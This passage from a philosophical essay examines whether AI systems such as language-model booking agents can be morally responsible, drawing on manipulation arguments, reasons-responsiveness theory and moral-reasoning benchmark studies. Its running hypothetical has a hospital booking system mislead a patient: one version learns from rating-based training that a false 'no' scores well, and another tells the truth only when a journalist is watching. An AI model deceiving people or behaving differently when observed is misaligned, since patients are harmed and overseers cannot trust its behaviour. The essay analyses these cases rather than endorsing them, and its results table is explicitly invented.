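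Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible only if they act from a mechanism, or way of deciding, that responds to reasons and is their own. People come to own a mechanism, roughly, by reflecting on their powers as agents and endorsing them. Fischer thinks Plum does not own the mechanism he acts from in Case 1, because the neuroscientists interfere with it directly. He thinks Plum can own his mechanism in Case 2, even though other people installed it.

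Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, replies that Plum can own the mechanism in Case 1 too. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, and people often behave badly after hearing that their team has lost, but nobody thinks they no longer own the way they decide. Pereboom therefore supposes that the neuroscientists add only as much selfishness as the murder requires, say fifteen units on an imaginary scale. If Plum had just received a large pay rise, it would have taken sixteen. He is therefore still responding to his circumstances, and the added selfishness is not irresistible.

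Whoever is right about Case 1, the ownership requirement gives little reason to excuse a machine because it had a designer. The neuroscientists in Case 2 did not override an earlier Plum who decided things differently, and engineers who build a new system do not override an earlier one. The new system's original training could give it a way of deciding that becomes its own. The system would have a better excuse if it had worked for years as a rational agent with settled values and engineers had then secretly replaced them. Ownership is still a real requirement, and the fixed program that searches only the main list fails it because it cannot reflect on how it decides.

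### A robot with every capacity

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something that robots lack, such as emotions or an understanding of moral reasons. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by supposing that engineers have built a robot that is conscious, has emotions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

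They rely on the idea that responsibility depends partly on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares this to a sunburn, since a burn that looks identical is not a sunburn unless the sun caused it. Mele supports the idea with a story about two philosophers. Ann loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented but has thought hard about her life and values many other things more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly instill Ann's values in Beth and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann and endorses her new life on reflection. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

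Hakli and Mäkelä's argument can be put like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent does not act autonomously when its action is rooted in a compelled value. A value is compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents it from giving the value up, or from bringing about conditions in which it could, and the agent did not arrange this itself.
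3. Engineers have to give a robot some values, and the robot cannot give these up.
4. So a robot is not morally responsible for actions rooted in those values.

The first premise is plausible for accountability but less so for answerability. A father may be unable to stop putting his daughter first. If he gives her a job that another applicant deserved, that applicant can still ask him to justify it and tell him that being her father was a bad reason.

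The same father is also a problem for the second premise. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a value can be compelled even if no agent instilled it, so a value that evolution gave him could count as compelled. If he cannot give up his love for his daughter, it seems he is not autonomous when he looks after her, which is hard to believe. A hard-liner would reject the premise altogether. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that a manipulator can give someone a whole new character and that this person is then responsible for the choices it leads to. Beth's case makes that hard to accept, but it is disturbing partly because the dean destroyed values she had worked out for herself, and a new robot has lost no such values. Mele also applies the idea of compulsion to a being whom a devil creates with fixed values, but intuitions about such a being are much less firm.

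Hakli and Mäkelä defend the third premise even for robots that learn. A robot with no objective would do nothing, so engineers have to give it one, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour and that it learns to maximise. They interpret this function as a value that the robot cannot give up. That may be right for a robot that consults its reward function as it works, but a language model in use doesn't normally consult the function that scored its answers during training. Its training has left it with tendencies, and whether it can revise them depends on the particular system.

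Ernie's case also shows that an agent can be designed without having compelled values. Diana planned his action before he was born, yet he could give up any value that motivates it. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist, and they wonder whether a robot could change like that. They have supposed that their robot can adopt whichever values it thinks are best supported by reasons, so it is not clear why it couldn't.

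### Looking for the source of an action

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that outside causes determine human character as well. They answer that the kind of determination matters, not determination itself. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that this does not answer compatibilists such as Fischer, who agree that determination is harmless but see no relevant difference between Ernie's history and anyone else's. Hakli and Mäkelä need a condition that ordinary people meet and designed agents do not.

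Gudmunsen adapts a proposal from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias to argue that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is whichever earlier factor is most reliably connected with the action across different circumstances. When someone decides to go home, the decision is normally the source, because they would have stayed if they had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take them home whatever they decided, the kidnapper is the source.

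Ernie differs from the clerk because Diana's choice of zygote is the source of what Ernie does, whereas parents who conceive a child only set off genetic processes that they do not control. Gudmunsen accepts that other people are the source of some of what a normal adult does, but not of enough to undermine that person's responsibility in general. But designers are usually the source of most of what their systems do, and Gudmunsen thinks this is true of every existing artificial system. Even a designer who wants to build an autonomous agent will normally fail, because the agent's abilities and limits still come from the design. Gudmunsen thinks an agent could be responsible, however, if its designer let an artificial form of evolution produce it.

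Suppose Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field. She meets the condition, because no other agent is the source of what she does afterwards, but she would fail it if the dean had arranged the field. Gudmunsen accepts this. It is hard to see why the dean's involvement should matter, though, since in both cases Beth has lost the same values in the same way and is equally able to reconsider the new ones. She can complain about what the dean did to her, but that does not obviously affect whether she is responsible for how she later treats her students.

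### Companies

People also set up companies for a purpose, and most people think a company can be responsible for what it does. A chemical firm that poisons a river can't excuse itself by pointing out that its founders created it to make money. So having a purpose that somebody else chose is not enough to excuse what one does.

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that companies are responsible and machines are not. Courtenage compares design to what the philosopher Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which people do whatever they want but others have secretly arranged what they want. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a community has its members conditioned from childhood to want only what they can have. Courtenage thinks design controls machines in this way but controls companies only partly, because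 a company's will depends on the wills of its human members, whom its founders did not design. A board can adopt environmental goals that the founders never considered. Engineers can change a machine's goals too, but they are not parts of the machine.

Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They think it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members control its basic purpose and how it makes decisions, and it can act only through them. A robot at least goes on acting without continuous human control. So even if human members make a company's conduct freer, it is not clear that the freedom belongs to the company.

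Courtenage also considers a machine that rewrites its own code, and replies that the machine would judge any change by standards that came from its original design. But Galen Strawson makes the same point about people in his Basic Argument, so this is no more of a problem for the machine than for the clerk.

### What the designer was trying to do

Designers differ in how closely they aim at what a system eventually does. Suppose a manager wants a particular patient to wait, and has the system trained until it is certain to tell her that there is no earlier appointment. The manager is then in much the same position as Diana, and the case for excusing the system is at its strongest. Fischer would say that the manager's intention is irrelevant even here. He is right that an intention can affect what a system is like only through what the designer does. But people who intend a result often keep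 adjusting things until they get it. Nahmias suggested that people may excuse Plum in Case 1 because they assume that the neuroscientists would have made him more selfish if he had started out kinder. Pereboom can stipulate that their equipment was not powerful enough to do this. But a real manager might well retrain the system every time it told a patient the truth, and then its own grasp of the reasons for honesty would make little difference to what patients heard.

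Other designers only instil a disposition. Suppose the developer trains the system to keep conversations short, without intending any deception, and the system lies to the patient for the sake of brevity. This is more like a strict upbringing than like Diana's plan. The training explains why brevity matters so much to the system, but it is a poor excuse for the lie if the system also accepts that it owes patients the truth and could give that duty its proper weight. Courtenage similarly allows that a robot whose only instruction was to make people happy by being happy itself might have enough freedom to be responsible, but does not say how general a design would have to be.

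A developer can also choose a training target and get a trait that nobody intended. Suppose the developer rewards answers that patients rate as helpful, and the system learns that a confident "no" gets better ratings than a complicated truth. Some soft-line replies do not apply to this case. The philosopher Robyn Repko Waller, for example, thinks Ernie is less blameworthy because Diana intended his action and brought it about, but nobody intended this lie. Gudmunsen's condition could still excuse the system, because it covers the accidental effects of what designers do. So could Hakli and Mäkelä's, if the system cannot give up the trait. But if the trait surprises the developer, and slightly different data would have produced a different one, it is less plausible that the developer's choices are the most reliable explanation of the lie. Much of what a language model learns comes from text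 that other people wrote for their own purposes, and the developer may partly be passing it on, as parents pass on their genes.

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana is not worried that Ernie will use his free will in a way she doesn't like. He takes her lack of worry as a sign that she has not given him the freedom to do otherwise. Developers who test a system for months and monitor it afterwards are clearly worried about what it will do. Their worry does not prove that the system is free, since engineers also worry about bridges, but it means that Todd's reason for doubting Ernie's freedom does not apply to the system.

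### Whether the designer's share reduces the system's

Holding the designer more responsible does not generally make the system less to blame. If a manager asks a clerk to lie and the clerk willingly agrees, the manager's guilt does not halve the clerk's. Compensation is different, because what one party pays does roughly reduce what others owe. A patient's loss has a certain size, and nobody else has to pay the part that a hospital has covered.

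When it is unclear whether a system can be responsible, assigning it a small share of responsibility is not a safe compromise either. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible for what they do together with people. That seems right, since a system must be capable of responsibility to have any share of it.

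A designer can still make a system less responsible by damaging its ability to respond to reasons. If the developer left the system unable to notice that a literally true reply would mislead a patient, the system is less open to criticism for misleading her. But the same would be true if a corrupted file had caused the damage and nobody was to blame.

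## What it takes to respond to reasons

A booking system that cannot detect that its reply will mislead a patient is less open to criticism for misleading her. How much less depends on what responding to reasons involves and how well a system must do it. Most philosophers who discuss this start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people, but their test concerns what would happen in other circumstances, and engineers can often find this out about a machine by running it in those circumstances.

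### The same mechanism in other circumstances

Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that responsibility requires. According to the definition in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008), an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Ownership of the mechanism matters mainly in cases of manipulation. Responsiveness depends on what the same mechanism would do if the reasons were different.

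Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism rather than the whole agent because of cases like Frankfurt's, in which someone stands by to intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Frank Zappa plays the banjo while a demon, Jerry Garcia, waits to make him continue if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix came in and asked him to play the guitar, Zappa would keep playing the banjo, but only because the demon would make him. Fischer leaves the demon out and asks what Zappa's own way of deciding would have led him to do. He would have picked up the guitar, so he was responding to reasons. Similarly, if a hospital has added a filter that replaces its booking agent's honest replies, a tester should remove the filter and see what the agent writes.

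For a language model, holding the mechanism fixed presumably means keeping the same weights, software tools and standing instructions while the conversation and the hospital's records vary. Including the standing instructions is debatable, because if the hospital adds "never mislead a patient" and the replies become honest, it may have given the same mechanism a new reason or made a different mechanism. Critics complain that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to settle such questions. When the issue is whether the system that served this patient could have done better, it seems fairest to count the instructions as part of the mechanism.

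### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Responding to a reason takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise that something counts for or against an action. Reactivity is the ability to turn that recognition into a choice and then into behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza use both to define three grades of responsiveness:

- **Strong:** whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice.
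- **Weak:** there is at least one possible situation in which the agent does all this.
- **Moderate:** the agent recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and acts on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* argues that responsibility requires moderate responsiveness to reasons, and uses two shoplifters to explain why. One knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but gives in. He is not strongly responsive, because he fails to act on a reason he recognises, yet he is surely responsible. If strong responsiveness were necessary, nobody could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong. The other shoplifter would hold back only if a teenager happened to be reading *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. That makes him weakly responsive, but it is no basis for holding him responsible.

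Receptivity requires a pattern of recognising reasons, because recognising a single reason may show very little. Todd and Tognazzini describe someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. It is hard to believe that she understands what is wrong with paying $5 million. Fischer and Ravizza propose an imaginary interview, in which someone who knows a person's values and beliefs asks about real and hypothetical cases and checks whether the answers make sense together. The pattern must also have some grounding in reality, but it need not be perfect, since everyone makes mistakes.

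Fischer and Ravizza ask much less of reactivity than of receptivity. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. Suppose Matilda is enjoying a dance so much that she keeps waltzing after hearing that her mother has been badly hurt, although she admits that she ought to go. She would have stopped for $1,000 or more. On their view, this shows that she had the power to stop for her mother too.

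### A hundred versions of one request

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose testers write 100 variants of the patient's request for an earlier appointment. In each, a cancellation has left a slot open, and there is sufficient reason to tell her about it, even if the hospital is keeping it for an emergency. The variants differ in why the truth matters to her. In one she is about to pay for a private operation, in another her sister can drive her only this month, and in another she asks outright whether the hospital is holding anything back.

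The testers write 50 more requests that differ from the original only in irrelevant details, such as whether she mentions the rain. Because a language model's words depend partly on chance, they run each request several times and record what happens in most runs. Suppose they can also reliably tell whether a system has noticed the reason, which may take more than asking it.

| Invented results | Notices the reason to tell the truth (of 100) | Acts on that reason (of 100) | Gives a true reply (of 100) | Changes its reply over an irrelevant detail (of 50) |
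|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Reasons-responsive machine | 80 | 60 | 65 | 9 |
| Rational agent | 98 | 90 | 91 | 1 |

The fixed program gives a true reply in 12 variants because staff have already copied the appointment to the main list. It would have displayed the appointment whether or not the patient had any use for the truth. Counting only true replies would credit it with honesty it doesn't have. It also scores best at ignoring irrelevant details, but only because it ignores nearly everything, including the patient's pain. A high score here is a good sign only if the system also changes its behaviour when something relevant changes.

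An appointment's being on the main list is a reason to offer it, and the program responds to that reason in the same sense that a thermostat responds to the temperature. A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it, whether the house is empty or has a sick child in it. That pattern isn't strange, but Fischer and Ravizza want the agent to see how reasons fit together and why one is stronger than another, and a thermostat has only one reading and nothing to weigh it against. The booking program handles more facts, but its programmers decided in advance what each of them would do. Neither device responds to any moral reason, so both fail the test for moderate responsiveness. If the programmers add a rule that marks a request as urgent when it contains the word "pain", the program will still miss "I can't sleep on that side any more".

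None of the three systems is strongly responsive, because that requires a score of 100 for both noticing and acting. The machine and the agent are at least weakly responsive. Whether the machine is moderately responsive depends on which 20 reasons it misses. The pattern is understandable if, in those variants, the patient only hints at why she needs to know. But if the machine notices her reason when she faces an eleven-week wait and misses it when she faces a twelve-week one, its pattern is as hard to understand as the ticket buyer's.

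The machine fails to act on the reason in 40 variants. In 20 of these it misses the reason, and a fitting complaint is "Didn't you realise that I would want to know?" In the other 20 it notices the reason and still does not act on it, and a fitting complaint is "You knew I needed to know." Another machine could also act on the reason 60 times, by noticing it only 60 times and acting on it every time. Testers who counted only how often each machine acted on the reason would rate the two equally honest. But people usually find it worse to mislead someone knowingly than through an oversight, so the first machine has more to answer for.

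### Whether one reaction is enough

Suppose another machine notices the reason in all 100 variants but tells the truth in only one, where the patient mentions that a journalist is reading the exchange. This machine is moderately responsive on Fischer and Ravizza's definition. They think a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, so they would have to say that the machine could have reacted to the reason in the other 99 variants, which is hard to believe.

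Alfred Mele raised the same problem with a human case. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone outside if the house had been on fire, because he fears fire even more. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that this makes him morally responsible for staying at home, since his fear is strong but not irresistible. They add that being responsible is not the same as being blameworthy, and they would not be inclined to blame him. That is consistent, but it leaves open the harder question of whether he is to blame, which matters to someone deciding whether to reproach him. In a later reply to Mele, *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) was willing to require more reactivity. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction to something as extreme as a fire might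 not be enough.

Fischer and Ravizza also discuss Brown, who is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu. He can resist it only when an especially strong reason gives him much more energy or focus than usual. They say a different mechanism is then at work, so his resistance shows nothing about the usual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael McKenna's objection that the same mechanism might equally be at work, but be able to react only to strong reasons. The booking machine's behaviour is even harder to attribute to a different mechanism, because its weights and instructions are the same whether or not a journalist is reading. Its one honest reply seems to show that it can react to the risk of exposure, and little else.

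McKenna and Paul Russell point out that if determinism is true, a person who ignores a reason would ignore it again in exactly the same circumstances. The evidence that she can react to reasons therefore always comes from cases that differ from the one for which people blame her. The same is true of a language model with the randomness switched off. This does not seem to be a good reason to give up the test, since people judge whether a pianist can play a difficult passage by how she plays similar ones, even if she has just got this one wrong. But the test should draw on a good number of similar cases, which counts against relying on a single reaction to a fire or a journalist.

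McKenna proposes requiring reactions in more than one situation. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (2012), Coates and Swenson leave the minimum open and argue that people above it can be more or less responsible. In their example, Marcia and Thomas have each promised to collect a friend from the airport, and neither turns up. Marcia has been seriously depressed, though not incapacitated, and found it hard to get off the couch. Thomas was watching a film he had seen many times. Both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, but Thomas seems much more to blame. Coates and Swenson's explanation is that circumstances would have had to change less for Thomas to act on a sufficient reason than for Marcia to do so. He would presumably have gone for much less than a million dollars. They also treat receptivity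 as a matter of degree, and use it to explain why young teenagers are less responsible than adults.

If two booking systems fail to tell a patient the truth, but one would have done so had she mentioned her pain and the other only if she had threatened to sue, the first was closer to doing the right thing and is more open to criticism for failing to. But closeness alone can mislead, because a quirk might make a system tell the truth in one very similar case and in no other. So it also matters how many of the similar cases it acts well in.

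### Blind spots

A system can have a good record overall and still miss one particular reason. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise that Jessica's pain, or Brian's, is a reason not to slap them, and he can hold back because of it. For some inexplicable reason he cannot recognise that your pain is a reason not to slap you. It seems unfair to blame him for failing to act on a reason he could not see. (They specify that he has no malicious motive, because some people think that malice would be enough to make him responsible.)

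Tony is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza whether or not his pattern of recognising reasons is understandable. If it is, he is responsible for slapping you. If it isn't, he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he can see why he shouldn't. They could reply that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but people do seem to have blind spots. They could more plausibly restrict this claim to reasons of the same type. A friend who sees that he should have kept his promise to Jim can hardly say he is unable to see that he should keep his promise to Jill. But the problem returns if Tony is blind to pain in general and recognises every other type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini suggest also requiring that the person be able to recognise the actual reason against what he did.

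Suppose a booking system responds well to medical urgency, disability and cost, but never treats the fact that a reply would mislead someone as a reason against giving it. If the system is answerable at all, a patient could criticise it for ignoring her symptoms, but not for deceiving her. So there may be no single answer to whether a system responds to reasons. We have to ask whether it can respond to the particular reason it ignored.

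### What language models recognise

Researchers can run many variants with present language models, so there is a good deal of evidence about which reasons the models recognise. One of the most ambitious tests is MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. It assesses a model's reasoning about a moral dilemma as well as its verdict. Experts wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A model writes an analysis of a scenario, and another model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. MINT Lab's review *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models averaged 77.5% for avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% for logical reasoning.

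Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results make models look worse than they are. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should consider, while the models had to write the analysis itself, which can be good without mentioning everything on the list. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write the same kind of list for 100 of the dilemmas, and an automated judge checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's list.

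| Model | Score for its written analysis (%) | Philosophers' points in the model's own list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| Four smaller models | 53.5–58.4 | 81.2–86.2 |

This is good evidence that the models know what sort of thing can matter morally. But the smaller models did almost as well as the larger ones at making lists and much worse at writing analyses, which suggests some caution. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. But it is also easier to include a consideration in a long list than to see how much it matters in a particular case, and the models listed many. When Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models' lists with the philosophers', they counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made.

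Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. Some required an analysis to make a point in a very particular way. When Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite these criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some increase was to be expected, because a more general criterion is easier to meet, but the original scores depended partly on how the criteria were worded. Nobody had given people the same task, so it is unclear whether 70% is better or worse than a person would score.

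Another problem is that such tests use scenarios already recognisable as moral dilemmas. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that most used scenarios that point out the morally relevant features. In a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, described in the MINT Lab review, models generally did better on standard scenarios than people without expert training. But when the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words, several models did significantly worse than people. Those models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed.

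Lazar is an author of all three studies, and their hopeful and sceptical findings are compatible. A model may be able to list what matters in a dilemma and still overlook it in an ordinary message. The patient whose sister can only drive her this month mentions this in passing, without saying that it raises a question of honesty.

### When irrelevant details matter

Other researchers have tested the same thing as the 50 extra requests, and found that morally irrelevant details can change a model's judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw and colleagues collected 60 pieces of emotionally charged text and imagery that had nothing to do with the moral question. Adding them could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. Negative material was especially likely to make the judgements worse. In *Robustness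 of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models show amplified versions of some human cognitive biases when they make moral decisions.

Language can have a large effect too. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in six languages. In one test, native speakers of each language had supplied the correct answers, so poor translation could not explain the results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of the gap may be because the models understand Hindi less well, and different communities may also judge some cases differently. But a patient who writes in Hindi has as much claim to the truth as one who writes in English,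 and a system that recognises this only in English has a serious gap in its ability to respond to reasons.

These findings do not show that the models fail to respond to moral reasons at all, since people are inconsistent in similar ways. Shaw and colleagues conclude that models lack stable values and that their results shift moral responsibility to developers. Developers are certainly responsible for testing their systems, but instability doesn't by itself excuse a model, just as it doesn't excuse a person in a bad mood. The important measure is how often a model's judgement follows the relevant facts when irrelevant ones push the other way.

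### Imitation

A model is trained on much of what people have written about lying, so it might give good answers by repeating what they wrote, without responding to the reasons. Julia Haas and colleagues raised this problem in *Nature* in February 2026. Joshua May, a co-author, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that moral performance is producing morally appropriate output, while moral competence is producing it on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May thinks current systems lack moral competence, though future ones might have it.

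Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with questions that are unlikely to be in their training data, such as one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They would also put the same question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to it depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers should then vary the relevant and irrelevant details separately. It matters whether someone is lying to his wife to hide a surprise party, but not whether he does it on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that had only memorised answers would probably get some of these variants wrong.

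Farid and colleagues compared more than 26,000 responses with training data and found only about 3% verbatim overlap. This is some evidence that models aren't simply copying text word for word, but they could still be paraphrasing arguments from their training data.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, gave 14 models short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and identified how each model's internal activity differed between them. These patterns of difference also helped to distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled as expressing the same concerns. Adding one of the patterns to a model's activity while it was running shifted its moral judgements in a predictable direction. So the models have internal representations of moral concerns, and these help to produce their answers. But a good mimic of human moral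 talk would also need to distinguish care from loyalty, so this does not settle whether a model is responding to reasons.

An imitator would follow what people tend to write, while a system that responds to reasons would follow the facts of the case. Their answers would differ where people usually write the wrong thing or have written nothing. If a model kept giving good answers to new cases like these, and changed them only when something relevant changed, it would be hard to see what its receptivity to reasons lacked, even if it had learned by imitation, as children do.

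### From judging to acting

Most of this evidence concerns what models write when asked for a moral judgement or analysis. That tests receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, much more than reactivity, the ability to act on them. A booking system does act when it sends a message, but it could say that misleading a patient would be wrong and still mislead her.

Even a model's written judgements may not fit the values it endorses. In a 2024 study described in the MINT Lab review, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract moral values and then asked them to judge particular cases. The models were fairly consistent within each test, but their questionnaire answers explained only 1–10% of the variation in their judgements of cases, compared with 17–38% for people. Both models are old, so newer ones need the same check.

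Research on agents in simulated environments suggests that moral knowledge can also improve what a system does. In a 2021 study mentioned in the review, Hendrycks and colleagues used a model of commonsense morality to steer an agent's choices, which reduced its immoral behaviour by 39% without making it worse at its task. But the researchers had to connect the moral knowledge to the agent's choices. Although an agent built on a language model may use the same network to judge and choose actions, training can still reward it for finishing a task quickly, regardless of what it would say about honesty.

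To measure the gap, testers could give a booking agent both lists of appointments, tell it to keep conversations short, and record what it tells patients in the 100 variants. They could separately ask the same model whether each reply would be acceptable. If the model called a false reply unacceptable as a judge but sent it as a booking agent, that would not by itself show that the agent knew the reply was unacceptable. The judge and the agent may not be the same mechanism in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because their instructions and tasks differ. A model's good answers in an ethics test are therefore weak evidence that the booking agent could have noticed that it was misleading this patient. Its replies to other patients in similar situations, under the same instructions, are much better evidence.

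## What a rational agent does beyond responding to reasons

Suppose a hospital's booking system detects the reason to tell the truth in all 100 variants of the patient's request, acts on it every time and ignores every irrelevant detail. No patient could complain about its answers, but it is not obvious that the system is honest in the way a good clerk is, or that it would make sense to reproach it if it gave a false reply next week. If it lacks anything, the difference may lie in why it tells the truth or how it would respond to having failed.

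### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Kant imagined a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His conduct accords with the reasons for being fair, but he is not responding to them. In *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, Safaei (2024) uses this example against a simple account that says people respond to a reason when the consideration that makes an act right also moves them to do it. The shopkeeper seems to meet this condition, because he takes care to find out what is fair and acts on it. An obvious repair is to require that fairness move him for its own sake, not as a means to profit.

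Safaei thinks this is still not enough, and uses an example from Paulina Sliwa to show why. Jean's friend has missed her bus and will be badly embarrassed if she is late for a meeting. Jean gives her a lift only to spare her this. That is the right thing to do, but only because nothing more important counts against it. If Jean would have driven her friend even when someone else urgently needed the car, she did the right thing partly by luck. Safaei therefore favours Errol Lord's proposal that responding to a reason means showing that one knows how to use it. Someone can have this skill without believing anything about reasons.

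A booking system could resemble either character. It might tell the truth only because its training rewarded it for avoiding complaints, in which case it would lie to a patient who could never find out. Or it might tell the truth so indiscriminately that it reveals who cancelled the Thursday appointment and why. Testers could catch both faults by adding the right variants to their tests. Much of the difference between acting for a reason and merely acting in accordance with it therefore seems to lie in responding to more reasons and responding to them better.

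Sandis adds in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* that a reason why someone did something may not be a reason for which they did it. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence but was not their reason for staying away. If they see a doctor because they keep oversleeping, the oversleeping is their reason for going. The fixed program's empty search result explains its message only in the way that oversleeping explains the missed lecture.

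### Weapons with no motives

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the same distinction to argue that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death (summarised in Simpson 2024, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*). They compare the weapons to a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, however good his record. A machine does not hate anyone, but they think it is like a sociopath, whom moral reasons do not move at all.

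Simpson thinks the argument is unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either, and that a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons may be better than soldiers who are only likely to act for the right ones. That seems a good reply about whether to deploy autonomous weapons, but it grants that the weapons cannot act for the right reasons.

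Whether machines can act for reasons depends on what acting for a reason requires. If it requires a belief that something counts in favour of the act, and machines have no beliefs, then machines cannot do it. But if Safaei is right that know-how is enough, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could not make their case just by denying that machines have beliefs. They would have to show that no machine could have the know-how.

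### Reasons for smoke detectors

Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that something can have reasons to act without being an agent. There is a reason for a smoke detector to sound its alarm when there is smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close when an insect stimulates it, but neither is an agent. Watkins thinks this is a serious problem for theories that explain reasons in terms of good practical reasoning, presumably because smoke detectors do not reason.

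Someone could reply that a smoke detector's reasons really belong to the people who want to know when their house is on fire. This is harder to believe about the flytrap, which caught insects long before anyone wanted it to. If Watkins is right, the booking program had a reason to offer the Thursday appointment and failed to do so. But that failure would not make it an agent, any more than a smoke detector becomes an agent when its battery is flat and it stays silent. The program would not be an agent even if it always did what it had reason to do, since a good smoke detector does that too.

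### Governing oneself

Christine Korsgaard thinks the extra element is self-government, which *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (Korsgaard 2010) describes as being able to do something because one thinks one ought to. She argues that biologists who see a rudimentary form of morality in the altruistic behaviour of our nearest animal relatives have neglected the form of moral motivation. An ape may share its food because it wants its companion to eat. A self-governing agent can also ask whether that desire is a good reason to share, and act on the answer. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a response to Korsgaard, quotes her view that people can distance themselves from their own mental activities and call them into question.

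A self-governing booking agent might be inclined to tell the patient, falsely, that there is no earlier appointment, because this would end the conversation. It could then ask whether ending the conversation justifies a false statement, conclude that it does not, and therefore tell her the truth. The rational agent that lied to her could have done this but either did not ask or ignored the answer. The system with the perfect score may be unable to do it, since it might go straight from each reason to the right reply without ever assessing an inclination. Many language models write out reasoning before they reply. That reasoning may include the right question, but it is self-government only if the answer affects what the model does.

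Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, argues that reflection cannot be what makes people responsible. Observing one's own mind gives no control over it, so a reflective person must also be able to change it to match a decision. But people already decide how something should be and then make it so in any intentional action. If it is unclear how people can be responsible for their intentional actions, adding another intentional action, performed on their own minds, does not explain it. Korsgaard's defenders could say that reflection is a special kind of activity, but Hieronymi replies that they would then have to explain why that kind makes people responsible.

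This is a good objection to treating reflection as the basis of all responsibility, but it does not count against the more modest claim that an agent able to question its inclinations can correct faults that would otherwise persist.

### Attitudes as answers

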